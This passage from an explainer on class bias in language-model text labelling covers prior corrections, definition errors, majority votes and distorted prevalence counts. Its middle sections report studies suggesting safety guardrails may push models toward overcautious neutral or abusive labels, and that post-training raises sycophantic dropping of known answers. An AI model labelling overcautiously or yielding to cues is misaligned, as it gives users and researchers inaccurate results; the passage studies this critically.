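| After batch correction | 1% | 40% | 46% |

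The correction gives C a severe class bias that it did not have before. On a forum where half the comments were hateful, the average would be zero and the correction would change nothing.

Contextual correction has a milder form of the same problem because it treats a 50/50 score as neutral. At best, it produces equal error rates, like C's, which still inflate the count on this forum. A team that knows the true class mix can account for it by multiplying each ratio by the share of its class. For the comment in the first worked example, this gives 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "hateful" and 1.60 × 0.9 = 1.44 for "acceptable", or about a 5% probability that the comment is hateful. But teams often label a corpus to find out its class mix.

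*Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models* (2023) also estimates the prior by averaging the model's scores over unlabelled texts, and treats contextual correction as the special case in which those texts are empty. It presents the simplest version as a heuristic whose assumption may not hold.

A few human labels remove the ambiguity. Reif and Schwartz's measure of label bias averages the model's scores within each true class and then across the classes, so that a common class does not count for more. For C's log-odds, this gives (3.2 − 3.2) / 2 = 0, which correctly shows no bias. Their proposed correction estimates the preference from the labelled examples in the prompt, and with 8 or 16 examples it left the least bias of the methods they tried.

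Zhou and colleagues also use labelled data to choose a strength setting, which multiplies the average before it is subtracted. They try values from −5 to 5 and keep the one that works best on the labelled texts. This raised the smaller PaLM 2's average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%. For Annotator C, the most accurate setting would be about −0.8, which would reverse the correction and raise the cut-off. Accuracy would then be 95%, but C would miss a third of the hateful comments.

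Telling the model the class mix in the prompt would be simpler still, but there is little evidence that it works. In *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026) tried this on five reviews with unbalanced classes and found that it had limited influence, with no evidence that it improved performance. Putting several studies into one request changed the model's decisions more, in ways that varied with the share of relevant studies.

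### One label for almost everything

In extreme cases, a model gives the same label to nearly every text, which Guo and Yuan call label collapse. They tested five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Two, Llama 3 and Qwen3.5, write from left to right like most language models. The other three are diffusion models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps. The prompts contained up to 30 examples, balanced across classes whenever the total was even, and each condition had 200 test texts, also balanced.

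The choice of label words strongly affected the results. One test tried ten pairs of opposites in place of "positive" and "negative", always with the same film reviews as examples. With "strong" and "weak", all five models worked. With "quiet" and "loud", four of the five collapsed to "quiet" when the prompt had eight examples. With "circle" and "square", all five answered "circle" every time. When the choice was "safe" or "unsafe", Qwen3.5 and one diffusion model labelled at least 97% of texts "unsafe", in every order and with any number of examples from four up. Even a space after the final colon of the prompt affected the direction of the bias.

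In 33 of 45 collapsed combinations of model and word pair, the direction matched the model's preference before it had any examples. With eight examples in the prompt, Guo and Yuan then applied the corrections:

| Correction | Collapsed conditions brought back to balance |
|---|---|
| Contextual | 16 of 45 |
| Domain-context | 16 of 45 |
| Batch | 45 of 45 |
| Length-normalised contextual | 0 of 15 |

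Batch correction restored accuracy in only 36 of the 45 cases. In the other nine, the labels came out balanced but no longer depended on the text in any useful way. In a follow-up with four classes, batch correction repaired 824 of 894 collapsed conditions, and contextual correction repaired 49. All of these test sets were built with classes of equal size, which is what batch correction assumes. The results show that the bias is mostly one fixed shift for each prompt, but not that batch correction would be safe on a corpus with a rare class.

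Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary (2026), in *TriCalRAG*, asked models whether five consecutive lines from a computer log showed an anomaly. They used 150 excerpts from each of four computer systems, half of them anomalous. Without examples, the 22-billion-parameter Mistral Small labelled 99% to 100% of the excerpts from three of the systems anomalous. Its accuracy on those three was about 50%, the same as guessing, although its F1 score of 0.67 to 0.72 looked respectable.

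To test whether a label prior was responsible, Patel and colleagues measured the probability that Mistral Small and Qwen2.5-14B assigned to the anomaly label. They counted any of the 24 combinations of model, system and prompt as degenerate if the model labelled fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the excerpts anomalous.

| Prompt | Uncorrected | Contextual correction | Batch correction |
|---|---|---|---|
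| No examples | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three similar past cases | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Labels can remain lopsided after batch correction because subtracting the average log-odds doesn't put half the texts on each side of zero. If 90 excerpts have log-odds of +1 and ten have −9, the average is already zero, so 90% keep the label "anomalous". Guo and Yuan's models apparently had more even scores.

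Only the third prompt fixed the problem. It gave the model the three most similar past cases with their correct labels, so the help varied by excerpt, whereas a label-prior correction is the same for all. Patel and colleagues conclude that a fixed preference doesn't account for the imbalance. However, the probabilities came from a separate run, and the main experiment used the models' written answers, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

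With no examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled too many excerpts anomalous for two systems (92% and 86%) and too few for the other two (11% and 18%). Llama 3.1 70B erred in the same direction on each system. The instruction was the same for all four, so a simple preference for one label can't explain the opposite errors. The cause could be the vocabulary of each log, as with the tweets in Fei and colleagues' study. The models may instead be applying the wrong criteria for an anomaly in that system, which correcting for the label prior would not fix. For one of the two systems where the models found too few anomalies, the original labels also apply to longer blocks of log lines than the models received.

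### Yes, no and the form of the question

Asking "Is this comment hateful?" instead of "Is this comment hateful or acceptable?" can considerably change how many comments are labelled hateful. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, started from the tendency of human respondents to agree with whatever a survey asks. He gave five models nine two-option tasks on legal texts, seven in English and one each in German and Polish, and worded each question in several ways. The neutral form named both options ("Valid" or "Void"), another asked whether the clause was valid, and a third asked whether the model disagreed that it was valid.

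The table gives the number of answers equivalent to the second option, such as "Void", out of 3,394 English questions. These are the "no" answers in the yes/no form and the "yes" answers in the "disagree" form.

| Model | Neutral | Yes/no | "Do you disagree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,391 | 2,004 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 2,088 | 2,660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 996 | 1,789 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 3,125 |
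| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,918 |

Rephrasing the question as yes/no increased the number of texts given the second option by between 31% and 203%. With Mistral Small, that option's share of the same texts rose from 20% to 62%. The German and Polish results had no clear pattern.

Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means, but the third column doesn't fit this well. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" endorses the first option, so a preference for "no" should have made that option more popular. Instead, all five models chose it less often. Braun compares the "no" answers in this form with the second option's count in the neutral form, although "no" now stands for the first option. The counts fit a general shift towards the second option at least as well. The neutral form also always named the first option first, so part of the shift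 could be a preference for the first position that disappeared when the question no longer listed both options.

The change was sometimes an improvement. With Mistral Small, correct choices of the second option rose by 181% and wrong ones by 49%. With Gemma 2, correct choices rose by 117% and wrong ones by 330%. Braun tried only one wording per form and only legal texts, so the size of the effect on forum text is unknown. A team would be wise to try both forms on a labelled sample before choosing one.

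Newer models still have such preferences, at least in logic. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models questions like whether someone who "is probably going to be at the party" might be there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 10 points more accurate when the correct answer was "yes" than when it was "no", while Claude Opus 4.7 was 25 points less accurate and GPT-5.4 mini 34 points less. Only nine models got more than half of the "yes" questions and more than half of the "no" questions right.

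These preferences also depend on the wording. When Hasan and colleagues replaced "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?", which has the same correct answer, Opus 4.7's share of "yes" answers rose from 10.0% to 66.4%. The second form is ambiguous in English, because people also use it to invite agreement. Still, a correction estimated with one wording would be wrong for the other.

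### Access to the scores, and reasoning models

All of these corrections need the probabilities of the label words, including the labels the model did not choose. The length-normalised version needs them for every token of every label. Anyone who runs an open model can read them, but several commercial interfaces withhold them. Patel and colleagues, for example, read them only from the models on their own machine, and judged Claude Haiku 4.5 by its written answers. A team without access can still run a rough check by sending the prompt many times with "N/A" or shuffled words from the corpus and counting the labels. This reveals a strong preference but does not give each comment a score that can be corrected.

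Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are a harder case. For them, the probability of a label is an average over all the lines of reasoning that the model might have written:

p(label | comment) = sum over all reasonings of p(reasoning | comment) × p(label | comment, reasoning)

The interface can provide at most the last factor, and only for the one reasoning that the model wrote. If that reasoning ends with "so this is an insult aimed at a religion", the label "hateful" is almost certain to follow, and dividing by a prior would hardly ever change it. Any preference for a label would already have affected the reasoning. The empty input is also a problem, because a model that reasons about "N/A" will probably remark that the comment is missing.

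Existing experiments do not settle whether reasoning removes the preference. Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off where possible and set OpenAI's open GPT-oss models to their lowest reasoning level. Those two models still leaned towards "no", by 23 and 32 points. In Kotte's audit, a prompt that allowed brief reasoning helped one small model and hurt another on the same task.

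## When the model understands a category differently from the codebook

Subtracting a label prior moves the scores of all comments by the same amount, so it can't change their order. If a model gives a non-hateful comment a higher "hateful" score than a hateful one, the non-hateful comment will still rank higher after the correction. This can happen when the model applies the category differently from the codebook, for example by treating every vicious insult as hate.

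A model makes a threshold error when it ranks the texts correctly but draws the line between the classes in the wrong place. It makes a definition error when it applies a different concept from the codebook's and therefore ranks the texts wrongly. Both errors can produce the same labels.

### Five comments, two causes

The forum's codebook counts attacks on people for their religion or ethnicity as hateful, but not insults over a politician's voting record. Suppose two models score the same five comments, and each labels as hateful any comment it scores above 0.5.

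| Comment | Codebook | Score from a model with a threshold error | Score from a model with a definition error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens a religious minority | hateful | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Calmly explains that an ethnic group is dishonest by nature | hateful | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Calls a senator a worthless rat over a tax vote | not hateful | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Swears at another user over football | not hateful | 0.65 | 0.80 |
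| Thanks another user for a recipe | not hateful | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both models flag the first four comments, which include the two hateful ones and two of the three harmless ones, so their confusion matrices are identical. Raising the cut-off to 0.85 corrects every mistake of the model with the threshold error. The other model reacts to tone, so it ranks the insult to the senator first and the calm slur fourth, and it makes at least two errors at any cut-off.

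### Telling the causes apart

To tell a threshold error from a definition error, a researcher needs a graded score for each text and a human-labelled sample with enough texts of both classes. The score can be the probability of the label or a confidence rating in the model's output. The researcher pairs every hateful comment in the sample with every harmless one and calculates the share of pairs in which the hateful comment scores higher, which is the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is 1 when the order is perfect and 0.5 when the scores are no better than chance. In the table, the model with the threshold error orders all six pairs correctly, and the model with the definition error orders three correctly.

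A low AUC doesn't prove a definition error, because the texts may be hard to classify. The researcher should therefore also choose the best cut-off on half of the sample, apply it to the other half and read the remaining errors. If most of them involve one kind of text, such as insults to politicians, the model is probably applying a different rule from the codebook's. The extra flags on border-control comments in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* seem to fit this pattern. Errors scattered over borderline comments suggest difficult texts or disputed labels.

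Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, makes a similar distinction using only the error rates. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the formulas, in which z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve:

separation = z(sensitivity) − z(false alarm rate)

cut-off = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false alarm rate)]

A negative cut-off means that the annotator leans towards assigning the label. Annotator A has a separation of 2.49 and a cut-off of −0.40, while Annotator C has 2.56 and 0, so A tells the classes apart about as well as C and differs mainly in its cut-off. But the formulas assume that the scores of each class follow bell curves of equal width. The two models in the table have the same error rates, so the formulas would give them the same separation and cut-off, although changing the cut-off fixes only one of them. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points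 out that AUC does not require this assumption.

*When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) reports a case where changing the threshold worked. The model had to pick the right answer from a menu, or reject the menu if it didn't contain one. On arithmetic, the model correctly rejected only 7% of the menus without a right answer at the default threshold. A new threshold, chosen on 20 cases, raised this to 79% on separate cases, while accuracy on the other menus fell only from 99% to 97%. On a counting task, the same procedure corrected just five cases and made two others wrong.

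*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found two different reasons why models apply a label too rarely. In a pilot, four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI, and rated their confidence. With every prompt, each model labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI. The confidence ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 still ranked the messages fairly well, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, so a lower cut-off would have improved its labels considerably. For GPT-5.4 mini the AUC was between 0.20 and 0.34. It usually rated human messages as more likely to be AI than the AI messages, so no cut-off could make its labels useful.

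Laubrock then examined six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Most of the versions trained as assistants treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI authorship, but the AI messages in this collection contained more verbs. In 23 of 36 combinations of model and text type, the model gave the same label to more than 95% of the texts. This looks like a strong label prior, and a batch correction would balance the labels. But where the model tends to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts, the balanced labels would be less accurate than random guesses.

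### Definitions that a model brings along

The message "you are awful at this" may be toxic in an online game, where it insults another player. It isn't hate speech, because it doesn't target a protected group, as Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) explain in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*. A model learns a concept of "toxic" from the many uses of the word in its training data, and that concept may not match the codebook's.

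*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) tested nine models from 2023 to 2025 on five datasets of toxic, hateful or offensive text, each with its own definition. The Caltech team asked each model to explain the concept in its own words, then measured how close in meaning the explanation was to the dataset's written definition. Models with a closer explanation tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 across 54 pairs of model and dataset after removing differences between the datasets. Measures of whether a model had memorised the texts correlated slightly negatively with accuracy, from −0.15 to −0.19.

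This check needs no labelled texts, so it gives an early warning with little effort. However, it doesn't show that having a concept closer to the codebook's causes a model to label better. A more capable model might be better at both explaining categories and labelling texts.

A definition error can also come from the prompt. When Casanova and colleagues swapped in definitions from other datasets, narrow ones that required an attack on someone's identity made the models label too few texts positive, by 7 to 12 points. Broad ones that included any rude comment made them label too many, by 9 to 13 points. On comments from Fox News, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the borrowed definition. The models' stated confidence was about the same whichever definition they were given.

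### Neutral labels and guardrails

Rogers and Zhang (2025) asked in *A bias towards neutrality?* whether safety guardrails lead models to label partisan texts as neutral. Guardrails are the training and instructions that keep a chatbot from producing offensive or harmful answers. In earlier work, they had used GPT-3.5 to sort posts about the war in Ukraine from Weibo, a Chinese social network, into pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian and neutral. GPT-3.5 labelled most of the posts neutral. The researchers and subject experts then reviewed the labels and changed many of them to pro-Russian.

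Rogers and Zhang gave the same posts and prompt to Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon 7B. They already knew how often each model refused to complete stereotypes such as "why are old women". Llama refused most often, followed by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon. All four labelled most posts neutral, and the models that refused more often also labelled more posts neutral.

Two unrelated rankings of four models would match exactly one time in 24, so the match alone is weak evidence. The sizes of the differences count against the explanation, because the models' refusal rates varied widely but their shares of neutral labels were nearly the same. Falcon, which often completed the stereotypes, chose the neutral label almost as often as Llama.

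The prompt's definition of neutral posts, as factual updates that don't assign blame, may explain more of the disagreement. One post reported that Hungary had refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy. The experts labelled it pro-Russian, presumably because they knew how such stories circulate in Chinese media, but the post fits the prompt's definition of neutral. The experts also started from GPT-3.5's labels, so their labels weren't an independent reference.

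Rogers and Zhang describe remarkable agreement among the four models, but it is clearer for the overall share than for single posts. In a sample of five posts that the experts considered pro-Russian, all four models gave the same label to only one.

### Whether post-training causes the leaning

Post-training is the stage in which developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Researchers often blame it for class bias. According to the survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), researchers in one study found that Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5 labelled too many texts abusive, and attributed this to safety training that rewards caution. Rogers and Zhang attribute an excess of neutral labels to guardrails, and Kotte suspects a similar cause for the missing "opposed" labels on abortion. Because post-training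 is used to explain such different errors, the explanation is hard to refute without a controlled comparison.

Newer models also favour one class over another. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 mini relabelled 7,838 texts that people had already labelled. It labelled 748 texts hateful that people had labelled harmless, and made the opposite error on 270. These counts don't show whether GPT-5 mini has a low threshold for labelling a text hateful or a broad concept of hate, or which stage of its training caused the bias.

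Laubrock gave the six open models the same prompt and texts before and after post-training. Post-training made the authorship judgments worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, reducing the separation between AI and human texts by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). It helped on a second task, judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", where it fixed the poor answers of several of the original models.

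The developers of some of these models had published a version after every training stage. Most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, and later training on people's preferences usually added little. Laubrock also fine-tuned one model several times on the same 20,000 conversations, with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news texts. Adding the judgments improved the answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed the order on chat messages. This is causal evidence that a small share of the training data can determine the direction of a model's bias.

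Two other matched comparisons differ on the size of such effects. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, led a model to drop an answer it knew. The rate rose from 5.3% before post-training to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 and found only modest changes in their preference for stereotypes.

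Post-training can therefore change a model's judgments substantially, but a researcher could not predict the direction of the change from the word "safety". None of these three comparisons covers hate speech or political stance, so the claims about cautious labels remain plausible guesses. A team with an open model could test them by applying the codebook with the versions from before and after post-training and comparing the AUC and the cut-off.

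### Rewriting the prompt

The obvious way to fix a definition error is to explain the category better. Casanova and colleagues tested this by first giving each model only the name of the task, then trying other prompts on the texts it had labelled wrongly. These prompts corrected 34.8% of the initial errors.

Other prompts corrected a model's errors much less often when its stated confidence in the wrong label was high. They corrected 51.8% of the errors made with 60% to 70% confidence, but only 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence.

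The 34.8% also includes prompts with the mismatched definitions, so it isn't a clean measure of better prompts. Some of the "errors" may also be correct answers to texts with a wrong reference label, which no prompt should change. A prompt can also correct many errors without improving accuracy. With two labels, a prompt that flipped 35% of labels at random would correct 35% of the errors but also make 35% of the right answers wrong. With one borrowed definition, Mistral Small 24B corrected 73.7% of its errors but changed 21.0% of its correct labels to wrong ones. The model started at 78% accuracy on average, and from there the corrections would add about 16 points and the new errors would remove about 16.

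Giving the models each dataset's own definition raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. For eight of the nine models, the AUC changed by 0.011 or less. The definitions seem to have moved the cut-off slightly without much changing how the models ranked the texts.

Rewriting the prompt helps most when the original left out a rule the model can apply. For example, a forum codebook that never mentions politicians should gain from a sentence that excludes insults over voting records. Rewriting the prompt can't supply missing context. Casanova and colleagues found that errors with very low confidence were often one-word messages from games, such as "noob" or "bot", which nobody could judge without the conversation.

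Telling the model how common each class is can also move its cut-off, but the shift may be the wrong size. When Laubrock changed the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge would have raised the log-odds of "AI" by 2.77 for every text. The base models mostly shifted by less than that, and most of the post-trained models shifted by more.

Labelled examples in the prompt can also change how a model ranks items. In Laubrock's study, 16 examples improved the separation in 8 of 11 conditions on the chat messages, while two examples hardly helped. Even with 16, some post-trained models still ranked the messages worse than chance.

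Further prompting corrects few of a model's labelling errors. Casanova and colleagues showed six of the models their earlier answers and added four labelled examples, then the definition, then a request to reconsider. After all three steps, the models had corrected 18.7% of a sample of their errors, and 8.5% of those made with more than 90% confidence. Automatic prompt optimisation, which used 100 labelled texts to select examples, did not improve average accuracy and lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B from 76.7% to 72.3%.

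A team without human labels also can't tell whether a new prompt has improved the labels or made them worse, as some prompts did in Kotte's audit.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Asking several models and taking the most common label also seems to need no human labels. The argument for it goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's work on juries in the eighteenth century:

1. Each voter is right more than half the time.
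2. The voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake on a text doesn't make another's more likely.
3. Therefore the majority is right more often than a single voter, and adding voters makes it more reliable still.

If three independent voters are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right when all three are, or when exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

If three independent models each label an item correctly with probability 0.7, their majority label is correct with probability 0.784. But if each model recognises 25% of invalid answers, the majority recognises only 15.6% of them.

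The first premise has to hold for every class separately, because when a text is hateful, the result of the vote depends only on how often the models recognise hateful texts. Here is what happens on the forum if three independent copies of Annotator A, or three of Annotator B, vote.

| Annotator | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Reported share (truth: 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A | 95% | 20% | 27.5% |
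| Majority of three As | 99.3% | 10.4% | 19.3% |
| One B | 40% | 2% | 5.8% |
| Majority of three Bs | 35.2% | 0.1% | 3.6% |

A is right more than half the time on both classes, so voting makes it more accurate on both. B finds only 40% of the hateful comments, so voting makes its class bias worse. Nearly all of B's false alarms disappear, though, which raises its accuracy from 92.2% to 93.4%, so a team that looked only at accuracy would conclude that voting had helped.

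### Judges that accept too much

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) show this problem with real models in *Beyond Consensus*. They asked 14 models to write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. One of the six already had labels, and labelling the other five took about 200 hours. Around 7.5% of the labelled feedback was invalid.

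The judges typically recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro found the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. A majority vote of all 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback.

Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, which rejects feedback if a few judges call it invalid. With a threshold of four votes out of 14, the veto caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The largest error in any model's estimated share of valid feedback fell to 2.8 percentage points, from 4.8 with a majority vote. The veto is a threshold repair in which the number of "invalid" votes is the score. It still requires human labels, which the team used to find that four was the best number.

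The veto also can't fix errors that the judges share. All 14 judges missed 26% of the invalid feedback, so even a single-vote veto would have let it through. If each judge independently caught 25% of the invalid feedback, only about 1.8% (0.75¹⁴) would get past all of them. A four-vote veto would then catch about 48%, well above the 30.9% it actually caught.

The most accurate method in the study estimates the judges' errors and corrects for them. It models the share of a writer's feedback that a judge accepts as a function of the share that is actually valid and the judge's miss and false alarm rates. With 14 writers and 14 judges, this gives 196 observed shares for 42 unknowns, but the equations can't distinguish valid feedback from lenient judging. Without human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points. With labels for one writer, the method matched the veto, and with labels for five,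 the largest error was 1.2 points.

That last figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Fitting on five of the six labelled writers leaves only one for the test, so the "largest" error is the error on a single writer, averaged over the six ways of choosing one. The veto's 2.8 points, by contrast, is the worst of six. The method also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rates for every writer.

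### Juries of one model

Running one model several times is cheaper than using 14, but the votes are far from independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models choose the better of two answers, at a temperature of 0.7 so that repeated runs could differ. On a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, errors from repeated runs of the same Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.944 to 0.972, where 1 means that all the runs succeed or fail together. For MiniMax models, the correlations were 0.664 to 0.706.

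The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Independent votes would have slightly lowered its accuracy, because it started below 50%. In the statistical model that Yang and colleagues fitted, a judge that is right 70% of the time stays at 70.0% with three votes correlated at 0.95, whereas three independent votes would raise it to 78.4%.

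Juries of models from different developers were also less accurate than they would have been if the models' errors were independent. The models may share training data, and they all receive the same prompt, so an ambiguous codebook can lead to the same errors in all of them.

The votes alone can't reveal such shared errors. Jain and colleagues suggest that future work could save human effort by having people label the answers on which the judges disagree most. That would miss the quarter of the invalid feedback that all 14 judges accepted, so people also need to label some texts on which the models agree.

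## How class bias changes counts and comparisons

Better prompts, label-prior corrections and majority votes rarely remove a model's class bias completely, so most teams analyse biased labels. The harm depends on the analysis. A model whose labels give a badly wrong count may still rank two groups correctly, and even an exactly correct total doesn't guarantee that the ranking is right.

### From error rates to a reported share

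Apparent prevalence, the share of texts that an annotator puts in a class, is the sensitivity times the true prevalence plus the false alarm rate times the rest. This is the sum that gave the break-even point earlier. Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives a more useful form:

apparent prevalence = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × prevalence

Reported prevalence is a straight-line function of true prevalence. It starts at the false alarm rate, which is the share of items the annotator assigns to the class when none belong to it. For every point of true prevalence, it rises by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0.75 points for A and 0.38 for B.

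| True share of hateful comments | A reports | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 20.1% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 20.8% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 27.5% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 21% |

A counts nearly as much hate on a forum with none as on one where 1% of comments are hateful. B's count is correct when 3.2% of comments are hateful, which is its break-even point, and it is too high below that rate and too low above it. B therefore undercounts hate on the original forum, but on a forum where 1% of comments are hateful, its count is more than twice the true number.

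### Why rare classes suffer most

Subtracting the true prevalence *p* from the apparent one, and dividing by *p*, gives the error relative to the truth. With *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate:

relative error = f × (1 − p) / p − m

Misses can lower the count by at most 100%, and only if the annotator finds none of the true cases. False alarms have no such limit, because the formula divides them by *p*, so their effect becomes very large when *p* is small.

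Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, faces this problem every day when it estimates the share of views that went to content violating a given policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws a random sample of the day's content, giving a higher chance of selection to items that many people saw or that look risky. A language model labels the sample, and the system then reweights the items to correct for their unequal chances of selection.

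Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the model has a recall of 0.90 and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Out of a million views, 1,000 are violations, and the model flags 900 of them. It also wrongly flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless views. The total of 1,899 overstates the number of violations by about 90%, although the model labelled 99.9% of the views correctly. Lowering the recall to 0.50 would bring the count closer to the truth, at 1,499. These rates are illustrative because Pinterest keeps its real prevalence figures confidential.

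Because false alarms inflate the measured share of violating content, Pinterest tunes its prompts to produce as few of them as possible while keeping recall above a minimum. It also treats a sudden rise in the share as suspect until people have checked the flagged items that influence it most. The company publishes the uncorrected share internally as long as the false alarm rate stays below about a tenth of it, and otherwise corrects the share by inverting the prevalence formula. Most of the false alarms are borderline items rather than plainly harmless ones, so an inflated share may still reflect content users would dislike, but it doesn't measure what the written policy defines.

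Overcounting also appears in much smaller projects. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, estimated how often a UK police force deals with people who show signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness. Officers say such people account for 40% to 75% of their work, and the figure matters for decisions about funding and which service should respond. The researchers ran a small model, based on Llama 3 8B, five times on each text from 2,977 incident logs and combined the answers. The combined answers still overcounted the indicators compared with human judgement. After using human labels to correct the counts, the researchers estimated that about one incident in five involved signs of mental ill health, with considerable uncertainty.

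### Equal error rates shrink a real gap

Researchers often care less about a count than about a difference, such as whether one forum has more hate than another. If the annotator has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, the false alarm rate at the start of the line is the same for both and disappears in the subtraction:

apparent gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

Suppose 10% of comments are hateful on one forum and 20% on another. Annotator A labels 27.5% and 35% of them as hateful. Both rates are far too high, and the gap between the forums shrinks from 10 points to 7.5, but the forum with more hateful comments still has the higher rate.

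| Annotator | Reports for 10% | Reports for 20% | Gap (truth: 10 points) | Ratio (truth: 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27.5% | 35.0% | 7.5 | 1.27 |
| B | 5.8% | 9.6% | 3.8 | 1.66 |
| C | 18.0% | 26.0% | 8.0 | 1.44 |

The measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (2 × balanced accuracy − 1), so an annotator with a higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the gap, but it may still distort the ratio. A keeps more of the gap than B, but its labels make the second forum look only 27% more hateful, when it has twice as much hate. An annotator that raised no false alarms but missed 60% of hateful comments would find hate rates of 4% and 8%, which cuts the gap by more than half but leaves the ratio intact.

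Medical researchers have long known that classification errors can distort comparisons between groups. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* calls equal error rates across groups non-differential misclassification and notes that, with some exceptions, they pull an estimated effect towards zero. *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* measured the effect on an odds ratio in simulations. When specificity was perfect and sensitivity was imperfect but equal in both groups, the estimate was typically 1% to 3% too high. With a specificity of 0.99, it was 8% to 38% too high, which always made the vaccine look less effective than it was. A 1% false positive rate had this much effect because few vaccinated people catch the disease.

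A smaller gap is also harder to detect. A team needs about 200 correctly labelled comments from each forum to detect a difference between 10% and 20% four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level. With A's labels it needs about 600, and with B's about 770. A language model can label the extra comments cheaply, if they exist. But a corpus of party manifestos or survey answers has a fixed size, so researchers may miss a real difference.

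Researchers also use the labels to explain other variables. Suppose hateful comments receive ten replies on average and others receive four, and the annotator's errors are unrelated to the number of replies. A researcher compares flagged comments with the rest. Only 35% of the comments A flags are hateful, so they average 6.1 replies against 4.0 for the rest, a difference of about 2 when the true difference is 6. The comments B flags average 8.1 replies against 4.4, a difference of 3.8. A is therefore the better annotator for comparing the amount of hate on two forums, but B is better for studying what happens to hateful comments. The accuracy of this second kind of study depends on precision and on the share of unflagged comments that are not hateful, both of which depend on the class mix.

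### Unequal error rates create and reverse gaps

Error rates that are equal across groups can't create a gap between the groups where none exists, and they can't reverse a real gap unless the annotator's labels are worse than random guesses. Error rates that differ between groups, known as differential error, can do both.

A model's false alarm rate can differ between groups even when it applies the same rule to every comment. Suppose a forum has a politics section and a sport section, and 10% of comments in each are hateful. The model finds 95% of the hateful comments in both. Like the model with a definition error in the previous section, it flags too many insults. It flags half of the harmless comments that insult a public figure and 5% of the other harmless ones. These insults make up a third of the harmless comments about politics and a ninth of those about sport, so the false alarm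 rate is 20% for politics and 10% for sport.

| Section | True share | Specificity | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 10% | 0.80 | 27.5% |
| Sport | 10% | 0.90 | 18.5% |
| Sport, if it had more hate | 15% | 0.90 | 22.75% |

The labels make hateful comments appear nine percentage points more common in the politics section than in the sport section, although the true shares are equal. If 15% of the sport comments were hateful, politics would still appear worse, even though sport would have the larger share. The two sections would look equal only if the share in sport reached 20.6%, more than twice the share in politics. Labelling more comments would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion.

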